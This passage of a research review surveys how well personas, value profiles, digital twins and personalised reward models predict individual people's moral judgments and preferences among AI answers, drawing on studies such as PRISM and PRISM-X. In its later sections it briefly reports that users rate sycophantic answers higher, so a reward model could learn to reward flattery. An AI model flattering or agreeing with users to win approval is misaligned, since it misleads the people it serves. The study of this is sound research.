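| Social acceptability, volunteers in 87 countries | 0.5% | 50.8% | 1% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 3% |

The last column is a fairer test of personas, because no description of a rater could explain why one comment is worse than another. Even so, 10.6% was the highest marginal figure in any of the ten datasets. Ratings of social acceptability are the closest to moral judgments. The persona variables explained almost a tenth of the variance in these ratings in one dataset and almost nothing in the other.

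These figures are not upper limits, because the regression assumes that each characteristic has the same effect on every text and so can capture only general harshness or leniency. If religious raters were stricter about blasphemy and more lenient about insults, the two effects could cancel out. A language model reads the text and could in principle apply the persona differently to each one. The regression also assumes linear effects and ignores interactions between the persona variables, which is why Hu and Collier call it a weak baseline for language models.

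Personas predict answers much better when a question divides people along the lines the persona describes. In the same kind of analysis, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarization made those votes unusually predictable.

### What models do with it

Next, they asked six large models, including GPT-4, to predict individual ratings from four of the datasets, with and without the rater's persona. Adding the persona changed R² by between −0.02 and +0.06 on average. For the Kumar ratings, the average error fell by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but R² did not improve. The personas seem to have moved the ratings closer to the right general level without helping the models distinguish between raters.

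A large gain from a persona can be misleading in the same way. In another toxicity dataset, adding the persona raised Llama-2-70b's R² from 0.17 to 0.40, although the persona variables explained only about 3% of the variance. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the longer prompt may simply have helped it rate the texts sensibly.

Models did better with 21 questions from the American election survey. Without seeing any respondent's answer to the question, one of the best models captured about 81% of the variance that a regression trained on those answers could explain. But when the persona variables explained less than 10% of the variance in answers, the model's predictions often captured almost none of that share. Value scores usually explain about 10% of the variance in a single judgment, or less, so a model given those scores is likely to miss most of what they could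 predict.

Those models are now old, but short personas have not become much more informative with newer ones. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tests how well models predict people's privacy decisions. Giving them a person's demographics, past experiences and privacy attitudes together raised the score by 4.7%, to 40.7%. Demographics alone made almost no difference. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 40.4% across all five user studies when given experiences and attitudes.

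When a persona contains nothing relevant to a case, the model must rely on its own tendencies, which differ from people's. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 of the moral foundations vignettes. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. A model asked to answer as someone who prizes loyalty may therefore start from too lenient a rating and adjust it too little.

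### Profiles written from past ratings

A developer can reduce the first loss by building the description from the user's own judgments. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, did this in four steps:

1. They divided each person's ratings at random into two sets.
2. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the first set and wrote a list of values and beliefs that the person might hold.
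3. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, read this profile and a new question, and gave a probability for each possible answer. The researchers trained it on half of the people.
4. They tested it on the other half, using the second set of each person's ratings.

They also trained versions of the smaller model that received the person's demographics, the past ratings themselves, or nothing about the person. The version that received nothing had learned how people in general answer, so any improvement over it comes from information about the individual. The table shows the percentage of answers each version predicted correctly in the four largest datasets.

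| What the ratings were about | Nothing about the person | Demographics | Written profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey opinions | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Toxicity of conversations | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Moral judgments | 59.2% | Not available | 77.3% | 77.9% |

Past ratings predicted best, followed by written profiles and then demographics. Political opinion was the exception, because demographics there included party and ideology, and ideology alone reached 59.2%.

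Each "rater" in the moral judgment dataset is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, and its "ratings" record whether an act is moral from that point of view. For refusing a vaccine, a profile centred on individual liberty led the model to give "moral" a probability of 92%, while one centred on the collective good led it to give "immoral" 94%. A real person may care about both. The 18-point gain on this dataset seems to be the strongest result for value profiles, but it shows that a model can recognise a value from its verdicts, which is much easier than predicting a real person's judgments.

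On the three datasets with human raters, profiles raised accuracy by 8.3, 4.3 and 3.9 percentage points. Sorensen and colleagues also measured usable information, which is how much a description reduces the model's uncertainty about the true answers. Profiles kept 71% to 76% of the usable information in the past ratings, but the ratings didn't contain much. They removed only 14% to 16% of the uncertainty that remained when the model had only the question, and profiles removed 11% to 12%. A written profile helped roughly as much as four to eight of the person's past ratings.

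The hate speech results also show the second loss directly. The ratings come from the Kumar dataset, which describes each rater with 18 variables. The model predicted 70.7% of answers correctly when given all 18, and 71.4% when given only how important religion was to the rater. Extra facts can't hurt an ideal predictor, so the model was probably using some of them badly. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the profiles. When smaller models wrote them for the toxicity data, predictions were worse than with no information about the rater.

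These profiles describe how someone approaches the rating task, with entries such as "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity", so they have little in common with a value typology. Their success supports describing people through judgments of the same kind, as Over and Greenberg did with personal weights, but it doesn't show that a Schwartz or moral foundations score would work as well.

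### Two profiles or eight

Sorensen and colleagues then tested how well a few shared profiles could replace individual ones. They took 100 of the written profiles, had the smaller model predict everyone's ratings using each one, and searched for the sets of two, four and eight profiles that together fitted people best. They then assigned each new person the profile in the set that best matched their past ratings. The table shows how much of the usable information in past ratings the shared profiles preserved.

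| What the ratings were about | Two shared profiles | Four | Eight | A profile for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of conversations | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| US survey opinions | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| Moral judgments (values, not people) | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

The paper's text gives 51% instead of 56% for US opinions with two profiles. With either figure, two types kept more than half the information for two of the datasets and none for the others.

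The difference probably depends on how many ways people disagree. The two toxicity profiles mainly separated raters who tolerated offensive language from those who reacted strongly to it, which is close to separating them by how harshly they rate in general. The two opinion profiles mostly separated liberals from conservatives, and predicted 59.3% of answers correctly, almost exactly the same as ideology alone. For hate speech, one rater may object to profanity and another to stereotypes, so two profiles leave out too many of the differences between raters.

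The eight shared profiles probably beat the individual ones because the researchers chose the shared profiles, and assigned people to them, by how well they predicted actual ratings. Gemini wrote each individual profile without testing it this way. A developer might therefore improve a written profile by drafting several and keeping the one that best predicts the user's past answers.

### Questionnaire scores in a prompt

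Other researchers have put value scores directly into prompts, but mostly to reproduce patterns across populations. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) gave seven models prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". The models filled in the PVQ and questionnaires about charity, personality and everyday behaviour. The correlations among the ten values formed the familiar circle and closely resembled those found in people.

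The researchers also compared how values related to behaviour in the models and in people. The match between the two sets of correlations averaged 0.59 when the prompt named the dominant value in one plain sentence, and 0.42 when it contained a completed PVQ with 40 answers expressing the same value, though some models used the questionnaire well. A developer who has a user's PVQ answers may get better results by first putting them into words.

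However, a plain sentence saying that someone "greatly values power" describes an unusual person. Yehudai and colleagues cite research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value, and they simulated that group best when they gave the model no value prompt. For such people, naming one value would leave out most of what the questionnaire measured.

Using real people's value profiles avoids inventing combinations of values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses scores on all nineteen values from 959 Americans who completed the 57-item PVQ, adjusted for each person's average rating. From these it selects 152 profiles that differ from one another as much as possible. This selection is sensible for checking whether a model responds to profiles at all, but typical users are more alike, so their profiles should change its answers less.

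Models also combine several values poorly. Kim and colleagues asked models to express five values at different strengths, from strong support to strong rejection. The value with the strongest positive setting dominated the answers, and the values meant to be rejected mostly drifted towards neutral. Some values, such as conformity, were barely adjustable even when requested alone. If the same happens with a full profile, a model's answers may reflect Ana's benevolence but not the balance among her other values, which Schwartz considers the important part.

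Their value profiles improved predictions of survey answers, from 56.6% to 59.1% for one model and from 51.2% to 55.7% for another. But each profile described a demographic group, and the target was the group's most common answer. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) also compared groups. They generated 93,312 fictional people, one for every combination of ten cultural variables, and found that the personas' answers broadly followed human group patterns. Since none of the personas corresponds to a real person, the result can't show how accurately a model would predict an individual's answers.

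### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model prompted with a long record of one real person's answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes the largest public dataset for building them, in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the dataset includes 279 questions on personality, 85 on cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences, as well as demographics, behavioural experiments and a pricing study.

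The twins, run on GPT-4.1-mini, predicted answers they had not seen with an average accuracy of 71.7%, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people's earlier answers predicted their later ones. More than a dozen variations in the prompt, format and model gave similar results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that agents built by Park and colleagues from interviews and surveys reached 86% of people's own consistency on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

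A model can reach figures like these, which sound close to the noise ceiling, without any information about the individual. Suppose 72% of people choose the same answer to a question, and each person repeats their own answer 82% of the time. Guessing the popular answer for everyone would be 72% accurate, which is 88% of people's own consistency. *Twin-2K-500* compared its results with random guessing, which doesn't take the popular answer into account.

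*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins given a person's full record with twins given only demographics. Their accuracy was 74.8% and 74.6%, a difference small enough to be chance, and both were modestly better than a model given no information about the person. The full record did help the twins rank people relative to one another, but the average correlation between twins' and people's answers was still only 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. If the answers were as repeatable as ratings of moral dilemmas, the twins would be capturing about 6% of the stable variation.

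A similar problem affects *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), in which twins answered survey questions for crowd workers. Their average error was 1.22 points on a seven-point scale, which the researchers describe as highly accurate. But if people's answers to each question had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, predicting the average answer for everyone would produce nearly the same error. The error fell to 0.97 for the half of answers where the model was most confident, but those may have been the questions on which people agreed most.

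When a twin does poorly, it is hard to tell whether the record lacks the relevant facts or the model failed to find them among 500 answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) points out that most methods don't show how past answers lead to a prediction. Its alternative identifies which answers affect a prediction, in which direction and for which kinds of question. So far it has tested this method on product pricing, where the relevant evidence may be easier to identify than for a moral judgment. Newer models may search a long record better than GPT-4.1-mini did, but they can't infer an opinion if the record contains no evidence of it.

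### Exaggeration and flattening

A model may also use the right fact too strongly. Suppose a value score correlates at r with people's judgments, and the model makes the score's effect k times as large as it really is. If the model is otherwise correct on average:

R² = r² × (1 − (k − 1)²)

If a value score has a correlation of 0.3 with a judgment, a model that gives the score its true weight explains 9% of the differences between people (R²). Exaggerating the effect by half lowers this to about 7%, and doubling it lowers it to zero. Tripling it gives an R² of −27%, much worse than ignoring the score. Because most value scores have small effects, a persona that seems only mildly exaggerated can easily more than double the true effect.

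Many of the usual tests would not detect a model that makes values far more influential than they are in real life. A correlation stays the same when all the predictions are twice as far from the average, and the R² that Hu and Collier calculated rescales the predictions before comparing them with people's ratings. Yehudai and colleagues' measure of the match between models and people has the same weakness. Such a model could also reproduce the pattern of Schwartz's circle. Developers should therefore also check the average error between the predictions and each person's actual answers.

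Models can also make the opposite mistake and understate how much people's answers vary. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found that digital twins' answers varied less than people's, and suggests that the twins may rely on demographic stereotypes. A model can understate the overall variation even while it exaggerates the difference between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have average ratings one point apart, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group. A model might put the averages two points apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 within each group. The overall standard deviation would then be about 1.0 instead of 1.6, even though the model had doubled the difference between the groups.

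*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that the problem is using a fixed persona, because different situations bring out different sides of a person. Someone may respond to a public warning as a parent in one case and as a distrustful citizen in another. The model will predict that no version of the warning works if the persona mentions this distrust, and that every version works if it doesn't. The argument fits the evidence that people's priorities vary with the topic.

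The paper goes further, claiming that no fixed persona, however detailed, can reproduce what distinguishes a person from their group. Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest this is too strong. In the toxicity data, demographics did not improve predictions, but fixed profiles written from past ratings did. Those profiles must have captured some lasting differences between people with similar demographics, though far from all of them.

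### Which values a text expresses

A model has to decide which values are present in a text, whether it is applying a value profile to a new case or inferring one from a user's writing. Models often disagree about this. Kim and colleagues had several models score texts from −10 to 10 for how strongly each opposed or supported a value. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Asking them to rank texts against one another reduced this to 29%.

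People also disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of the nineteen Schwartz values. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others, while others saw little humility in it.

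Across 5,211 posts, two people's rankings of the values in the same post correlated at only 0.20 on average, even though all the raters had passed a short training and test. The measure is strict, because most posts express few values and a small change in one rating can reorder many of them. But some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value was related to how readily they saw it in posts. The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto what they read.

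People disagreed most about humility and the two halves of benevolence (caring and dependability). A model that gives the friend's lie one label for everybody would therefore miss any difference between how Ana and Ben read it.

Epstein and colleagues instead tried to predict how each person would read the values in a post. Without further training, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.17 with people's, lower than the correlation between people's own rankings. Training it on posts that people mostly agreed about raised its correlation with people's rankings to 0.29. The researchers then adjusted its predictions using each person's answers to 25 questions about how strongly particular posts expressed particular values, which raised the correlation to 0.33.

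About three quarters of the total improvement therefore came from learning how people in general read the posts. Some of the rest may have come from the second step's larger training set, which covered 3,000 posts instead of 600. Correcting the model's general reading of a case would be the easier first step for a developer, because it doesn't require asking the user more questions.

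## Predicting which AI answer a person prefers

AI developers usually ask users which of two answers to the same question is better, rather than how wrong an act was. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the first answer's score minus the second's gives the log-odds that a person prefers the first. The London researchers used the same formula to rank acts by severity.

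A person's choice between two AI answers is a less direct sign of their values than a moral judgment is. Suppose the friend asks a chatbot whether he was right to cover for his colleague. One answer tells him in two sentences to own up, and the other explains warmly and at length why loyalty matters. If Ben picks the second, he may share its view of loyalty, or he may like its tone, its length or a practical suggestion near the end.

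### Linking choices to people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) pairs people's ratings of AI answers with information about the people who gave them. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey, described their own values and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person was meant to have two conversations about anything, two about something connected to their values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Researchers turn these ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one.

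In the survey, participants mostly agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether it should reflect their values (an average of 54, with a standard deviation of 26). A value profile might therefore matter a lot to some users and hardly at all to others. But these general ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular answers, so they may not be enough to identify the users for whom a profile matters.

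Participants in PRISM wrote their own questions, so two people almost never judged the same answers. This makes individual differences harder to study. If Ana seems to prefer gentle answers and Ben blunt ones, that may be because she asks about her family and he asks about tax.

### The reasons people give

Yao and colleagues used PRISM to examine how often people mention values when explaining what they liked. They used only the conversations about values or controversial subjects, where values should matter most, and had a language model classify the reasons participants gave in their written feedback. Some participants gave several.

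| Reason | Share of feedback mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factuality | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with values | 11.4% |

They also estimated how much the preferred and rejected answers differed in the Schwartz values they expressed. The share of people mentioning values rose from 5.7% in the quarter of pairs with the most similar values to 15.5% in the next quarter, then fell to 13.9% and 10.4% as the difference grew. If values drove most choices, people should mention them more often as the difference grows.

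Yao and colleagues conclude that preferences are an unreliable sign of agreement with values. That seems right, but 11.4% probably understates how much values matter. PRISM's feedback question asked what was good, bad or missing in the whole conversation, not why the participant preferred one answer. People may also leave out a real influence or be unaware of it. For example, someone who agrees with an answer about abortion may call it helpful or accurate. Errors in estimating the values in each answer could also hide a steady rise, especially as the models were told to keep answers to about 50 words. PRISM separately asked participants to rate how much values and other qualities had influenced their choice. Comparing those ratings with the value differences would be a more direct test.

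### Learning what matters from choices

A reward model can be fitted to one person without asking for reasons at all. Three teams proposed nearly the same method in 2025: Bose, Xiong and colleagues, in *LoRe*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Each treats a person's score for an answer as a weighted sum:

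score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The features describe the answer and are the same for everyone, while the weights belong to the person. Over and Greenberg's personal weights have the same form, but they wrote their list of principles in advance. Here the features are hidden dimensions that a neural network learns from the choices:

1. Researchers collect choices from many people and record who made each one.
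2. Training adjusts the features and everyone's weights together until the scores predict the choices as well as possible.
3. For a new person, the features stay fixed, and a short series of choices is used to estimate only the weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression.

Suppose training finds two features that roughly track bluntness and detail. The short answer to the friend scores 2 for bluntness and 1 for detail, and the long one scores 0 and 3. Ana weights bluntness at 1.0 and detail at 0.2, so her totals are 2.2 for the short answer and 0.6 for the long one, and she has about an 83% chance of preferring the short one. Ben weights bluntness at 0.2 and detail at 0.8, so his totals are 1.2 and 2.4, and he has a 77% chance of preferring the long one. The model predicts that they will disagree, even though it represents nothing about loyalty or honesty.

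Learning features that work for new people requires choices from many different people. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the wider population. With many raters, it is roughly proportional to:

√((variation within raters ÷ choices per rater + variation between raters) ÷ number of raters)

Here, variation means variation in the model's prediction errors. Asking the same raters for more choices reduces only the first term. By this formula, a fixed total number of choices is therefore best spread across many raters making one choice each. A new user still has to make several choices before the model can estimate their weights.

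### How many features and choices

Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six features when they had 40 choices from each new user. They estimate that 10 to 20 choices are enough if the system picks the pairs of answers for which its predictions are most uncertain. With 15 such pairs, it predicted preferences as well as with more than 40 random pairs. Barreto and colleagues got good results with 32 features and about 30 choices. With 10 choices, their model predicted about 70% of preferences correctly.

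Both results rest mainly on simulated people. Barreto and colleagues' raters were formulas that rewarded or penalized each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Shenfeld and colleagues used PRISM, but had to add preferences generated by language models because their method needs several people to judge the same answers. Predicting real people's preferences might take more than six features, or those preferences might be too inconsistent for a model to estimate even six weights.

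### The gain over one model for everyone

A fair test compares a personal model with a shared model trained on other people's choices. The table shows the percentage of real people's preferences that each model predicted correctly. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a version of PRISM filtered for difficult cases and for users whose preferences seemed suited to personalisation.

| Test | One shared model | Personal model |
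|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues: PRISM, new users, about 4 examples each | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Bose and colleagues: summaries of Reddit posts, new users, 50 examples each | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues: filtered PRISM | 63.3% | 65.3% |

The ten-point gain in the first row is surprisingly large for about four examples, and the other gains are much smaller. Three earlier personalised models reached only 57% to 58% on Zhang and colleagues' test, worse than a single model for everyone. Zhang and colleagues did not include the method from *LoRe*. The filtered and unfiltered tests aren't directly comparable. Sorensen and colleagues also tested value profiles on PRISM but gave the results little weight because the dataset was too small for precise comparisons.

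Zhang and colleagues' method has a language model use the user's past choices to write a new persona and scoring scheme for each question. Averaging 16 of these attempts with schemes based on eight similar users raised accuracy to 68.1%. The schemes based on similar users alone reached only 57.7%, which suggests that people of the same type are a poor substitute for the user's own choices.

In a preliminary experiment, they also gave a language model different descriptions of PRISM participants. The model predicted 62.4% of preferences correctly without a description, 63.3% with demographics, 63.2% with what participants had written about their own values, and 64.2% with participants' instructions for how an AI should behave. These differences are small enough that some may be due to chance, but the order makes sense, since instructions for an AI are closer to the choice being predicted than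 a general statement about honesty or family.

Even the best general-purpose model in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, was less than 76% accurate in every domain. Reward models given no information about the user also beat chance, so some of that accuracy reflects what people in general prefer.

### Testing with the people themselves

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether users prefer the answers a personalised system writes, which predicting their past choices doesn't show. They estimated the weights of 28 volunteers from 15 choices each. The volunteers then preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But the personalised answers may have been better partly in ways that almost anyone would like.

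Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in an experiment, reported in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned and chatted with four systems without knowing which was which. All four were based on Llama 3.1, mostly on a small version. The researchers tuned one system to each participant by learning a weighted combination of shared components, much like the hidden features above.

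| System | Chosen as best after the first answer |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual's past ratings | 31.8% |
| Tuned to everyone's ratings pooled together | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Original model with a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general liked. In a direct comparison, the individually tuned system would beat the pooled one only about 53% of the time, a borderline statistically significant advantage. After longer conversations, the two systems' chances of ranking first did not differ significantly, though participants rated the individually tuned one 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Individual tuning may have added little because the original ratings contained too little information about each person. Outdated preferences are probably not the main reason, since 92% of participants agreed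 that their instructions from 2023 still described what they wanted.

Answer length was associated with a larger difference in people's choices than individual tuning was. Each additional 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, so an answer 100 characters longer than an otherwise similar one would be chosen about 61% of the time. Length also explains much of the poor performance of the system with a user description, which gave the shortest answers.

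With length held constant, participants gave higher ratings to conversations that were more specific, more sycophantic (flattering and quick to agree) or more like talking to a friend. Whether the model took clear positions made no difference to the ratings. The preference for sycophancy makes values harder to infer. If Ana and Ben hold opposite views, each may prefer the answer that agrees with them, and a reward model could learn that people like agreement without learning what either of them believes.

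The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, description of their values and instructions for an AI. It picked the participant's favourite system 40.1% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32.3% when it held its own, about what it would have achieved by always naming the individually tuned system. Participants were not fully consistent themselves, ranking their highest-rated system first in only 68.8% of cases, although they gave both answers in the same sitting.

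### Whether the hidden dimensions are values

Shenfeld and colleagues learned features from simulated users to whom they had given stylistic preferences, such as liking long or short answers. The learned features also look stylistic. GPT-4 labelled them with descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Recovering some of the preferences they had put in is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show which dimensions distinguish real people.

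Zhang and colleagues' scoring schemes are closer to real evidence, because a language model wrote them based on the choices PRISM participants made. They include depth, nuance, structure, sensitivity and openness. Most of these concern how an answer treats a subject rather than which side it takes. None obviously matches a Schwartz value or a moral foundation, although someone who values universalism might well want answers that cover several perspectives.

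Comparing labels is a weak test because different sets of features can produce the same predictions. In the example with Ana and Ben, a model could use the sum and difference of bluntness and detail instead, with adjusted weights, and give every answer the same score. A feature that looks nothing like benevolence could therefore be part of a combination that closely tracks it.

In a better test, the same people would fill in a value questionnaire and make many choices between answers that differ in values but not in length or quality. Researchers could then check how well the questionnaire scores predict the whole set of weights. PRISM has ratings of AI answers but no standard value questionnaire. Yao and colleagues' Re3Culture dataset includes such a questionnaire but doesn't record choices between AI answers.

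### Asking which values should govern an answer

A developer could instead ask users directly about their values. Re3Culture participants ranked theirs before writing their own answers. A language model judged that 95.3% of the answers fitted the ranking, and that 84.5% still fitted when the top two values were swapped.

The first figure is unsurprisingly high, because participants wrote each answer just after ranking the values and were told to let the ranking guide them. On a stricter measure, 34.9% of answers clearly reflected the order participants gave, and 12.5% appeared to reflect the reverse. If the judge was equally likely to see either order by mistake, only about 22% of answers really reflected the participant's order. The order therefore helps somewhat to predict what a person will write, but most of the agreement comes from which values are on the list. Replacing the whole list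 with another participant's list for the same question would show how much the choice of values matters.

The test also concerns answers people wrote themselves, not answers they would choose from an AI. To find out whether the rankings help predict that choice, researchers could generate two equally long and detailed answers, one from Ana's ranking and one from Ben's, and see which answer each person prefers.

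Ranking values for every question would be tedious. Yao and colleagues found that value priorities were most similar among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic, so a community's usual ranking might serve as a starting point.

People seem willing to be asked about their preferences. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave methods based on their explicit preferences or ratings an average acceptability of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from other information. Inferring psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable methods. What people say they prefer may also differ from what they choose. Someone might rank honesty first and still pick the reply that flatters them, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score flattery more highly.
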